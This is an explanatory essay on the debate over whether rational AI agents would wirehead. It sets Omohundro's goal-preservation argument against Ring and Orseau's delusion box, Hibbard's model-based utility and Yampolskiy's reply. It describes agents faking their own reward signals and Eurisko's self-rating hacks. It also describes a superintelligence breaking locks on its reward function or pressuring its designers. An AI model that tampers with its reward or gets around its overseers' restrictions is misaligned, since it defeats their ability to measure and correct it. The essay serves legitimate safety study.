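# Yampolskiy's wireheading argument against Omohundro's claim that AI agents guard against counterfeit utility

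## Omohundro's 2008 argument that rational agents will resist counterfeit utility

In artificial intelligence, wireheading is when an agent raises its own measure of success by tampering with the measure itself. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a rational AI would refuse to do this because a faked reading would not bring it closer to its goal. Roman Yampolskiy replied in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) that no real agent predicts the effects of changing itself well enough for this protection to last, and that wireheading remains an unsolved problem.

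Both men are computer scientists. Omohundro was then working on self-improving software at a company called Self-Aware Systems. He posted the paper in November 2007, and it appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of the First AGI (artificial general intelligence) Conference.

### Utility, reward and the wirehead rats

The argument takes its idea of rationality from economics. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro describes a rational agent as having two separate parts. One is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible future a number for how much the agent values it. The other is a set of probabilities that encode the agent's beliefs about the present state of the world and the likely effects of its actions. To decide what to do, the agent works out the expected utility of each action open to it and takes the action with the highest. Expected utility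 is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to *o* if it takes *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*.

A chess machine whose utility function is the number of games it will win might have to decide whether to study a new opening without knowing how much studying would help. If it sees a one in four chance of 40 extra wins and otherwise expects none (the figures are invented), studying has an expected utility of 10 wins. The machine will study unless another use of the time has a higher expected utility. Afterwards it observes what happened and revises its beliefs.

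The agent in this scheme does not need to receive anything. A reward signal, by contrast, is a number the agent receives as a measure, accurate or not, of how well it is doing. It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, as is a counter that records games won. A proxy usually increases as the agent makes progress toward the goal. The dispute is about what an agent does once it can increase the proxy without making that progress.

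The word "wireheading" comes from experiments James Olds and Peter Milner ran on rats in the 1950s. In Yampolskiy's account, they implanted a wire electrode in a reward area of the rat's brain and gave the animal a lever that delivered a small shock there. The rat pressed the lever without rest and would cross an electrified grid to reach it. It lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early. Yampolskiy uses "counterfeit utility" for the general case, in which a measure of success is high without the success it is supposed to reflect. He finds many examples in human life, such as forgers who print money without producing goods and students who buy or steal grades without learning anything. Several of these examples come from Omohundro, who added that teachers joined in the cheating once their pay depended on test scores.

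### Why a self-improving system would guard its goals

Omohundro defines "drives" as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He begins with self-improvement. A sufficiently capable system can rewrite its own software or rebuild its own hardware, and both improvements and mistakes can affect its whole future. He therefore expects the system to study itself closely before making changes. He also expects it to write out its goals explicitly, since goals that are only implicit in a complicated program may not survive several rounds of rewriting.

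Omohundro did not think designers could prevent self-improvement by forbidding it. He argued that a machine without access to its own code would treat the barrier as a problem to solve, and that one with a built-in revulsion against editing itself could build an outside assistant to run the improved algorithms.

Omohundro relies on the expected utility theorem to determine what form the explicit goals would take. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the theorem in the 1940s, and later economists extended it to cases where nobody knows the objective odds. Roughly, an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising some expected utility is liable to lose resources for nothing. Omohundro gives the simplest case in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving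 from one to the next, wasting petrol.

In the same talk, Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. He remarks that if the species had evolved among such bumpers, males with this habit would have lost out to males without it. But evolution removes only the weaknesses that put an animal at a disadvantage in its environment. A self-improving system can search for weaknesses that nothing has yet exploited, and he expects it to keep removing them until it is close to the rational agent of economics.

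This is the least rigorous step in the argument. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of the paper, points out that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser. The theorem shows that other systems are open to losses in certain situations, but a system might accept those losses or never meet those situations. Omohundro grants that full rationality usually requires too much computation, so real systems will only approximate it within their resources. He also restricts the claim to the system's own assessment. If its model of the world is wrong, a change that it rates as a loss may in fact be a gain. It must also be possible for a change that it rates as a gain to be a loss, and Yampolskiy later focused on this possibility.

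In a 2011 talk at Monash University, Omohundro described theoretical models in which one can prove that rational self-modifying systems will avoid changing their own utility functions. Other researchers were publishing mathematical versions of the claim at about the same time. He added that minds with limited computing power show the same drives "in many regimes". This is a weaker claim than the one about fully rational minds, and it leaves open which regimes he meant.

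A system that maximises expected utility judges a change to its utility function as it judges any other action, by using the function it has now. If it replaced its current function, U, with a new one, V, its future version would pursue V. By the current agent's estimate, that would nearly always produce less U than continuing to pursue U. How well the results would score under V doesn't affect the agent's decision.

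In *Foresight Vision Talk* (2007), Omohundro compares this to deciding whether to try crack for the first time. A person can picture their future addicted self in total bliss and still decline, because they are not yet addicted. Omohundro's 2008 paper gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist alters to enjoy burning books. Omohundro thought the agent, before being altered, might consider this worse than death, since a dead agent would not burn books. On this argument, agents tend to protect their present utility functions from being changed, which is called goal preservation.

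The paper then extends its conclusion from the utility function to the instruments that measure utility. According to the abstract, almost all systems will "protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurement systems from corruption". These claims are separate because an agent can falsify the measurement without changing its utility function, which is the case the chess example describes.

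### The chess counter

The machine's utility function is the total number of chess games it will win in the future. To use this function, it needs a model of the world and of itself acting in that world. It also keeps a counter in memory of the games it has won so far. For this machine, wireheading would mean raising the counter directly instead of playing chess.

Omohundro has the machine consider raising the counter. Its internal model predicts that a version of itself that did this would win fewer games, because it would spend time on the counter that it could have spent playing. The plan lowers the expected number of wins, so the machine rejects it. The machine also has a reason to prevent any part of itself from behaving this way, since it would lose games as a result.

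Invented figures for an hour's work make the structure plain:

| Action | Games won | Added to counter | Value if utility is games won | Value if utility is the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play chess | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Raise the counter | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Omohundro takes up the case in the last column in his next paragraph, to answer why humans are so vulnerable to drugs if rational agents are not. Suppose the chess machine evolved instead of being designed, and had no access to its own internals while it evolved. Evolution might then have given it the utility function "maximise this counter", with the counter connected to a sensor that registers wins. As long as the machine could not reach the counter, it would play excellent chess, and an observer could not tell it from the machine whose utility function values winning itself. Once it has access to its internals,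 it will correctly conclude that it can do far better by raising the counter directly than by playing chess.

On Omohundro's account, self-modification is safe from this failure only when the agent knows itself and represents its true goal rather than a stand-in signal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the talk he gave on the paper in March 2008, he said that whether an AI is open to wireheading "depends very critically on exactly how you formulate your utility function". A machine told to make a register as big as possible will find the shortcut, he said, but the problem does not arise if the function is stated in terms of what should happen in the world.

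Omohundro therefore does not promise that intelligence prevents wireheading. A clever machine with the wrong utility function wireheads sooner than a stupid one, because it notices the opportunity. The first machine is protected because its model represents chess games and winning correctly, but the paper does not explain how to build such a model. Naming "games won" as the goal is easier than getting a program to value the games themselves, because everything the program knows about them arrives through sensors and memory.

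Omohundro was aware of at least part of this difficulty. In another talk he considered an agent that assigns no utility to the possibility that its beliefs about the world are wrong. He had hoped this would stop a simple agent from spending endless resources on checking those beliefs. But such an agent might have no interest in discovering its mistakes. If learning the truth takes any resources, the agent does better by its own standard to act as though it were in the world where its utility is high. Omohundro compared this to the choice of pills in the film *The Matrix* and called the consequence disturbing. He also described the way an agent's internal meanings attach to the world as "very murky". An agent can therefore have a reason to leave its own errors uncorrected even when its utility function is about the world rather than a signal, though this is not wireheading, since the agent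 alters no counter.

Omohundro's explanation of human weakness also raises a difficulty. He says that pleasure accompanies a judgement of high utility and is produced by brain chemistry that people can manipulate. He holds that pleasure is only a signal of what people really want, and that most people recognise, at least intellectually, that they don't really want to smoke crack in a corner. On this view, addiction is a corruption of the measuring system and a form of irrationality. But the evolved chess machine makes no mistake when it raises its counter, because it values the counter itself. If people are built like that machine, the addict is being rational. If they are not, the machine does not fully explain addiction. Perhaps humans are a mixture, with goals of their own and an evolved signal that can overpower them. Omohundro does say elsewhere in the paper that addicts often describe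 two sub-personalities that take control at different times.

### Exceptions and defences

Omohundro lists three situations in which an agent would change its utility function after all. Each arises because the function is physically stored in a machine.

- The function may refer to its own stored form. His example is an agent whose utility is the total time during which its stored utility function is constantly zero. To get any utility it must overwrite the function with zero, after which it has no motive to do anything, including change back. He thought designers unlikely to build this, since they want to direct what a system does and not what it has written inside it.
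- Storage may be scarce. If the function takes up a large share of the agent's memory, the agent might delete a part that it never expects to need. This is risky, because circumstances change, and improbable, because utility functions are usually small.
- The agent may want to make a threat credible. By adding a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and letting an opponent see it, the agent may deter an attack. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman, and notes that the agent must also convince the opponent that the change is real.

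In all three cases, the change rates well under the agent's present utility function, so these exceptions to goal preservation are consistent with the reasoning behind it. An agent may also build helpers with utility functions unlike its own. A chess machine that needs a lot of sorting might create an assistant whose only goal is to find better sorting algorithms. It would then have to choose that goal carefully so that it still served its chess playing.

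Outside such cases, Omohundro expects a system to go to great lengths to protect its utility function. It would harden its hardware, keep copies of the function in several places, use error-correcting codes against accidental damage, and use encryption or hashing to detect malicious edits. It would take the most care while modifying itself, because it is then deliberately open to change. He points to attacks on the Java platform, where hostile programs got past its protections by posing as system updates.

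Omohundro is much less definite about the measuring systems, and says it is not yet clear which mechanisms an AI would adopt to protect them. He sees several tensions that any design would have to manage. The system must be able to modify itself but not its utility function or its measurements. Its components should strive for high utility without forging the measurements, and should explore different strategies while still acting as a unit. The system will need something like an internal police force or immune system, and must ensure that this does not itself become corrupt.

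Omohundro suggests looking to human institutions for methods, but their efforts are arms races in which no defence has worked permanently. Governments print banknotes that are hard to copy, and forgers learn to copy them. Online shoppers learn to ignore reviewers with only a few reviews, so sellers pay established ones. Even with drugs, he attributes most people's escape from the worst addictions to a mixture of legal and social restraints, counselling and rehabilitation programmes, and medicines against addiction.

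Omohundro's only example from software, Eurisko, is of the same kind. Douglas Lenat developed the program in the 1970s to make discoveries in many fields, partly by changing its own rules of thumb. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it had contributed to a good result. Eventually a rule arose that only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. This parasitic rule earned a very high rating because it "appeared to be partly responsible for anything good ...".

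Yampolskiy reproduces this account and adds a second failure that Lenat reported. Eurisko changed its own standards overnight so that making no errors counted as highly as making new discoveries, then met the new standard by doing nothing until morning. Neither episode contradicts Omohundro, because his argument concerns agents that model themselves and foresee the results of a change, and nothing in the accounts suggests that Eurisko did either. The parasite does show why Omohundro thought a system would need internal policing, since a single rule corrupted the ratings without any decision by the program as a whole. Yampolskiy reports that Lenat's remedy was to move the reward function's code where Eurisko could not edit it. Omohundro's view of barriers implies that if a system valued the rating itself, this lock would hold only until the system was capable enough to find a way round it.

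## Mathematical versions of the dispute, 2011 to 2012

Omohundro made his argument in words, and it depended on the stipulation that the chess machine's utility function was about games won, not about the counter. In 2011 several researchers began to put the question into equations. Writing a utility function as an equation requires specifying its input, and that input largely determines whether the agent will cheat.

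Much of this work builds on AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation, and its history is the record of all its actions and observations. It predicts future observations by considering every computer program that could have produced its past ones, giving more weight to shorter programs. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can prove things about it. AIXI is a reinforcement-learning agent, so each observation includes a reward signal, and the agent's utility at each step is the reward it has just received. According to *Delusion Box*, an online summary of the subject, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

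### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out when an agent of this kind would take that opportunity. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. Every observation passes through the box, which at first leaves it unchanged. But with any action, the agent can also send the box a program that rewrites the observations. The box represents anything a real agent might use for the same purpose, such as the hardware that delivers its reward.

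The agent does not know at the start that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and the agent leaves it alone. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the agent programs the box to show a constant reward of 1. It gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not, so using the box is worth at least P. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r in a world with a box and at best 1 in a world without one. That choice is worth at most rP + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore sure to win once

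P > rP + (1 − P), or equivalently P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, for an agent that averages a reward of 0.8 from honest work, and 0.5 for an agent that gets no reward from it. The agent may well switch sooner, because the calculation assumes the best possible result for honest work in a world without a box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make P high enough for the argument to hold, so it would stay away from the box only if honest work gave it the maximum reward.

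They compared four agents, which differ mainly in their utility functions:

| Agent | What its utility depends on | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Whether its observations meet a set goal | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Whether it predicted its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | How far it has narrowed down what its environment could be | Not consistently |

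The reinforcement-learning agent is Omohundro's evolved chess machine in another form, and he would have expected it to cheat. The goal-seeking agent is more troubling because it has an explicit goal. That goal does not protect it, because its utility function tests for success using observations alone. The value of reaching the goal halves with each extra step. If honest success takes ten steps and a convincing fake takes seven (invented figures), the agent is sure to choose the box once P exceeds 2⁻³, or one in eight. A chess machine that counted a win whenever its camera showed a checkmate would have the same weakness.

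The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to do this, since it would learn nothing about the world behind the box from observations it had programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems with proofs.

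Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. Ring and Orseau remark in a footnote that this design would not stop an agent from using the delusion box. The agent can keep its utility function intact and still fake the observations that the function scores. Omohundro had claimed that AIs would protect both their utility functions and their measurements, but this agent protects only its utility function.

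Such an agent would not necessarily sit idle, either. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can collect the maximum reward for as long as its code survives. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent that aims only to preserve its original code. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake the reward and let all other information through, so it can still watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite what they see, which prevents them from seeing danger. A goal-seeking agent might therefore first look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box.

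### Scoring the future by the present utility function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, also expected reinforcement-learning agents to seize their rewards whether or not they did what their designers intended. He contrasted them with an "observation-utility maximizer", an agent that uses its own utility function, U, to score its history of interaction with the world. Dewey argued, as Omohundro had, that this agent would not replace U with something easier to satisfy, because it would judge the change by its current U. For the same reason, it would not falsify its own memories.

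Dewey also argued that a "properly designed" U takes into account how reliable the agent's sensors are. If the agent tampers with a sensor, the agent's history will contain evidence of it. U will then give the favourable readings little weight as evidence about the world, so the agent will gain nothing by tampering.

An example from Tyler's *The Wirehead Problem* shows how much depends on the words "properly designed". An AI has the task of cooling the planet and learns the temperature from a set of thermometers. If its goal is to lower the readings, its best plan may be to put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Under Dewey's proposal, U would assign no value to cold readings produced this way, but someone has to write a U that can distinguish them from readings of a cooler planet. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also judges every plan by its current utility function, yet it still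 uses the box, because that function depends only on observations and ignores the actions that produced them. Dewey's first argument covers agents with either kind of utility function, but his second covers only agents whose designers have already solved much of the problem.

Dewey suggested having the agent learn its goal. It would start with a large pool of possible utility functions and weight each one based on what it observed. Yampolskiy later objected that such an agent might learn to value the wrong thing.

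### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tried to show how a utility function could be about the world when the agent has only its observations. He began with the example of his dogs, who were out of sight but who he was confident were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs themselves and judged their happiness from his mental picture of the house. Watching a film would not change that judgement, because he knew the film was make-believe.

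Hibbard's agent works out its utility in two steps:

1. It infers a model of its environment from its history, including its own actions. The model is the program *q* that best explains the history *h*, with a preference for shorter programs. Formally, *q* maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q), where ρ(q) is the program's probability before any evidence comes in.
2. It computes utility from the model's internal states. Since it cannot be sure what those states are, it averages over the possibilities: u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × U(h, z). Here *z* is one possible sequence of hidden states, and U(h, z) is the utility the agent gives to it.

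An agent like this can learn that its delusion box changes what it sees but not the world. Faking an observation then adds nothing to its utility and leaves it with less information.

Designers must write the utility function before the agent's model of the environment exists. Hibbard proposes that they write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and that the agent find the matching parts of the model it has learned. He assumes that algorithms for this matching are available but does not describe them. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The method requires some prior knowledge of the environment, and Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world. He considers chess, Omohundro's example, an easier case because designers know the environment completely and can program the model in advance.

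Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples. In the first, the agent must infer a variable it never sees from two that it does see, in a world that departs from its regular cycle about once in a hundred steps. The agent could overwrite its observations, but that would make its guesses worse. In the second, the agent in effect guesses the position of a switch, which stays put for four steps and then takes a new position at random. The agent scores 1 each time it guesses the next position correctly. It can see the switch, but it can also overwrite its own view of it. If it keeps watching, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other. The agent prefers to watch because this averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 if it always overwrites its view.

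Both examples reward accurate observation directly, because the agent scores only by matching the state of the world. Hibbard says they are demonstrations and do not prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. He also notes that the incentive to keep observing depends on uncertainty. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation.

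He does offer a proof on a separate question, which is whether an agent that avoids self-delusion might rewrite its utility function so that it no longer did. In this part of the paper, the agent chooses at each step both an action and the policy it will follow from then on. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Hibbard's proposition is that the agent will always keep its present policy, and with it its present utility function. He makes three assumptions:

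- The agent discounts the future at a constant rate, so that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before.
- The environment can neither read nor change the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so a tie leaves things as they are.

The proof is by contradiction. If some other policy were strictly better by the agent's current standard, it would also have to be strictly better at the next step, after at least one possible observation. But the present policy picks the best available combination of action and future policy at every step, so no other policy can be strictly better. Everitt, Filan and colleagues later proved a stronger theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

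Hibbard points out that the proposition is not specific to model-based agents. It therefore also applies to a reinforcement-learning agent that meets the three assumptions. Such an agent would keep its utility function and go on using the delusion box. The proof supports Omohundro's claim that agents preserve their goals, but his claim that they guard against counterfeit utility still depends on the two examples.

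The proof also measures every option by what the agent expects to happen, so it cannot rule out a change that the agent has misjudged. At the end of the paper, Hibbard writes that there can be no guarantee of an agent's behaviour, because it "may make a mistake" or fail to stop others from corrupting it. He adds that even approximations of AIXI need too much computing power for real agents, and hopes someone will combine this mathematics with a theory of limited knowledge and resources. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short summary of his approach, he plays down the danger of a bad model, arguing that it would cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is true, but an agent that can misjudge a pistol can presumably also misjudge a change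 to its own code.

### Gandhi and the pill

By 2012 some writers were arguing that whether an agent would wirehead depended on its utility function. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) set aside reward maximisers, which might wirehead, and assumed that an advanced AI would have a utility function over states of affairs. Tyler named two conditions for resisting wireheading. The agent must judge changes to its goals by its current goals, and those goals must accurately represent what it is supposed to bring about. He thought the second condition caused most of the trouble.

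The best-known informal argument deals with the first condition. Yudkowsky imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want to kill anyone now and knows the pill would make him more likely to. Yudkowsky concludes that, in ordinary circumstances, rational agents modify themselves only in ways that preserve their utility functions. He presents this as a "folk theorem", a result that people in a field accept without a formal proof. He specifies that Gandhi "correctly predicts the effect of the pill", a condition Yampolskiy would later dispute.

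Gandhi's goals happen to be good, but by the same reasoning a murderer would refuse a pill that made him peaceful. Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, argued that there was no simple way to make a self-improving AI turn out well, and recommended starting with detailed learning of human values.

Yampolskiy describes a recent "consensus" that agents able to predict the consequences of self-modification will avoid wireheading. As evidence, he quotes the Gandhi passage alongside Omohundro, Dewey, Hibbard, Schmidhuber and Tyler. Some of these writers were more cautious. Tyler, whom Yampolskiy cites for the consensus itself, wrote that nobody had yet rigorously proved that real systems would act as if their goals were stable once they could modify themselves.

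## Yampolskiy's 2014 argument that the protection will fail

Yampolskiy's paper and a new article by Omohundro both appeared in Müller's *Risks of artificial general intelligence* (2014), a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro had posted a preprint of his article, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), in February 2013, and Yampolskiy submitted his paper that April. Yampolskiy cites only Omohundro's 2008 paper, so he is answering that version of the argument.

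Yampolskiy concludes that wireheading in rational self-improving agents above a certain level of ability "remains an unsolved problem", meaning that nobody has shown such agents are safe. He mostly does not make the much stronger claim that they will choose to wirehead. Near the end, he writes that nothing stops a smart system from adjusting its reward mechanism to serve its current goals and "making a mistake" that corrupts it. A little later, though, he describes the whole paper as having treated wireheading as "a potential choice". His arguments are similarly mixed, and some of them would prove more than he concludes.

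### Locks, resets and rivals

Omohundro's argument is the last of nine possible remedies that Yampolskiy reviews. The first is to hide, encrypt or hardwire the reward function, as Lenat did with Eurisko. People have always lived under a similar restriction, since they cannot directly edit their DNA or their neurons. Yampolskiy expects it to work for early machines and for any that are less capable than humans. With a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than people, he expects it to backfire:

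- Without access to its reward function, the machine may be less capable than an unrestricted one.
- It will probably break the security, or get a third party to do so.
- If it realises that its designers shut it out on purpose, it may try to influence them by any means necessary.

Yampolskiy also doubts that a utility function that resets itself after each edit would prevent wireheading, because the agent could make one temporary edit after another. Competition might eliminate wireheading machines, which would stagnate while others improved, but a superintelligence might have no competitors.

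Omohundro also thought that barriers would fail, but a chess machine that values winning games has no reason to break one to get a fake count of wins. Yampolskiy therefore gives five other arguments against Omohundro's claim about that machine.

### One wrong decision in a hundred

Yampolskiy argues that a rational agent cannot always tell which changes rate well under its current values, though he does not dispute that it would approve only those changes. He says no agent can compute the future exactly, because the universe is chaotic and a single quantum event could affect everything else. Even if an agent judged changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, which would be superhuman, one decision in 100 would be wrong and lead to an unsafe change. Since a superintelligent machine will make trillions of decisions a second, he concludes that it will "go astray as soon as it is turned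 on".

The point about physics is weaker than it seems, because an agent can compare two actions without predicting the whole universe. The chess machine only needs to know that it would win fewer games if it spent its time editing the counter, and quantum noise gives it no reason to doubt this.

Yampolskiy also cites a more relevant theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953. It shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. An agent that wants to know whether its rewritten self would still pursue chess faces this kind of question. It could avoid the difficulty by giving up any rewrite it can't check. In his new article, Omohundro took a similar approach to systems that people build, using formal methods (mathematical proofs about programs) to make them "provably safe but limited".

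The arithmetic is simple. If each decision has a probability *p* of going wrong, independently of the rest, the chance of making *n* decisions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 99% accuracy, this gives:

| Decisions | Chance of no error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

An agent that makes a trillion decisions a second would need an error rate of about one in 100 trillion to have a 99% chance of making no errors in its first second. But the calculation depends on several assumptions, and Omohundro could challenge all of them.

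Most of a machine's decisions would be ordinary ones, such as which chess move to make, but Yampolskiy's argument treats every decision as a self-modification. A machine that considered changing its utility function once a day would take 69 days to reach an even chance of error, rather than a fraction of a second.

Yampolskiy's argument assumes that every error is harmful, but an agent can also err by rejecting a good change, which leaves its goal as it was. In an excerpt from his article *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro calls the utility function "the most precious part of a system". An agent that valued it so highly would presumably demand strong evidence before changing it, so most of its errors would be needless refusals.

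**Nobody corrects the errors.** An independent check that caught 99 of every 100 errors would cut the error rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The protections Omohundro listed in 2008, such as error-correcting codes and encryption, are less help because they would not flag a change the agent itself had approved.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors with a common cause, such as a false belief, tend to cluster. For a given average error rate, clustering makes a long run without errors more likely than the formula implies. Checking by a copy of the agent is also less reliable, because the copy would share the false belief.

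**The error rate is constant.** A self-improving agent might get better at judging changes. Suppose its first change has a one in a million chance of going wrong, and the chance halves with each later change. The total risk is then less than

(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) / 1,000,000 = 2 / 1,000,000

however many changes it makes. A falling rate is not always enough, though. If the chance of error were 1 in 100 for the first change, 1 in 200 for the second, 1 in 300 for the third and so on, the sum would grow without limit and the agent would be certain to fail eventually. Even so, it would have about a 75% chance of getting through its first trillion changes.

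All these rates are invented, including Yampolskiy's 99%. Nobody knows how accurately a self-improving machine would judge its own changes, or whether its judgement would improve faster than its code became harder to understand. So although the calculation shows that a high probability of being right about each change is not enough for lasting safety, it does not show that the machine will fail quickly.

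Omohundro expected systems to deliberate carefully before changing themselves, but a careful agent may still accept a risk. Suppose a rewrite has a 99% chance of raising the chess machine's future wins by 10%, and a 1% chance of ruining its goal so that it never wins again. The rewrite multiplies expected wins by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089, so the machine should accept it. After 100 such rewrites, its expected wins are about 5,000 times what they were, but there is a 37% chance that its goal is still intact.

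This machine has taken a series of good bets, as an expected-utility maximiser should, and has probably lost its goal without misjudging anything. Yampolskiy does not make the argument in this form, but this version supports his conclusion without relying on trillions of decisions.

### From a mistake to wireheading

A wrong decision need not lead to wireheading. An error might leave the chess machine wanting to play draughts, to lose, or to do nothing. Any of these would defeat goal preservation without involving counterfeit utility. As *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out, an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler ways to fail. Yampolskiy does not explain why "unsafe self-modification" should lead to wireheading.

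Eurisko suggests one possible connection, since the easy standard it adopted led it to shut itself off for the night. An agent that happens upon an easy goal has no reason to change again, while one with a demanding goal keeps improving itself and so keeps risking further errors. Over many changes, agents might therefore tend to get stuck with easy goals. This is speculative, and Eurisko is weak evidence for it, since nothing suggests that the program judged its new standard by the old one.

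Yampolskiy also describes a failure that can begin without any edit to the utility function. In an "ontological crisis", an agent learns something that changes its basic picture of the world, and its utility function no longer fits that picture. For example, a chess machine might discover that its opponents were simulations it could create at will. It would then have to decide whether beating them counted as winning. If it wrongly decided that it did, it could produce easy wins without limit. Omohundro's argument therefore requires the machine to represent winning correctly and to keep doing so after new discoveries.

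Agents may also change their goals deliberately, without any error. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might accept new goals that kept some of its old ones to avoid destruction. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström similarly proposed that an AI might alter its utility function to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail more effectively. Such an agent could foresee the results and have no interest in counterfeit utility.

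### A pill with unknown effects

Yampolskiy illustrates the problem of prediction with Yudkowsky's story of Gandhi, who refuses a murder pill because he knows what it does. An agent that finds a pill in real life does not know what it does. It can analyse the ingredients and try to work out their effects on its body, but Yampolskiy considers a perfect analysis "next to impossible".

If the pill is lying on the ground, Gandhi has good reason to leave it there because he doesn't know what it does. The example is more troubling if he is ill and the pill is probably a cure, because he may stay ill if he refuses it. Omohundro's self-improving system always faces this kind of choice, and it will accept a great many changes to itself. Unlike Gandhi, it can write the changes itself and test them on a copy, but a short test may not reveal what the copy would do years later.

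Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy observes that most people object to direct changes to their values but usually do not mind gradual, indirect ones, such as those from advertising or state education. A machine that assessed each small change separately might likewise approve a series of changes that it would have refused if proposed together.

### Time horizons

The value of a change also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the chess machine wins 10 games a day, and a rewrite would stop it from playing for 30 days but then let it win 12 a day. The rewrite is worthwhile only if the machine looks more than 180 days ahead. Yampolskiy argues that a perfectly rational agent would have to compare the results at infinitely many future times, which no agent with limited resources could do directly.

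Omohundro's machine values all its future wins, so its utility function determines how far ahead it should look. If it looked less far ahead to save computation, it might reject a useful rewrite, but it would still have no reason to forge its score.

Yampolskiy also mentions that people use hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a delayed reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. This can make an agent's preference between two rewards change as they get closer. Suppose the machine divides the value of future wins by one plus the delay in days. Today, 10 wins in 10 days are worth 0.91 and 15 wins in 12 days are worth 1.15, so it plans to wait for the 15. On the tenth day, the values are 10 and 5, so it takes the 10.

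If the machine foresees this, it has a reason to change its discounting now, so that its later self will keep to the plan. Hibbard's proof avoids the problem by assuming that the agent discounts at a constant rate. Changing the discounting is an exception to goal preservation, but it would make the machine's goals more consistent, not easier to fake.

### "Goal fulfilment in general"

The fourth argument does concern a choice by the agent. Yampolskiy suggests that an agent that fully understands its own design may realise that, whatever its function specifies, its overall aim is "goal fulfilment in general". It could then give itself easier goals and enter what he calls "wirehead heaven". He presents this only as a possibility.

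Omohundro would answer that the agent has learned a fact about itself without acquiring a new desire. Someone may accept that all their actions serve their own desires and still not want to replace a desire to raise their children well with a desire to count to ten. They judge the replacement by what they want now, and so does the agent.

Yampolskiy would be right about an agent programmed to "get the highest possible output from whatever function is stored here". Its best plan is to swap in an easier function, because its utility comes from the output, just as the utility of Omohundro's evolved machine comes from the counter. Whether an agent takes the loophole therefore depends on what its designers built.

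This argument also fits poorly with Yampolskiy's first, because one requires an agent that cannot reliably predict the effects of changing itself and the other requires an agent that understands its design completely. Different agents could fail in these two ways, but the arguments do not give a single explanation of why a capable agent would wirehead.

### Why people wirehead

If rational agents refuse to wirehead, we need to explain why some people do it. Yampolskiy argues that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, and that without a real goal, wireheading is as valid as any other activity. He thinks people are less likely to wirehead the more committed they are to something, such as a cause or the care of a child, and gives Gandhi and Mother Teresa as examples. People who achieve a great ambition such as fame, he says, often turn to drugs. He calls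 someone with a goal they would not give up for anything "essentially wirehead proof".

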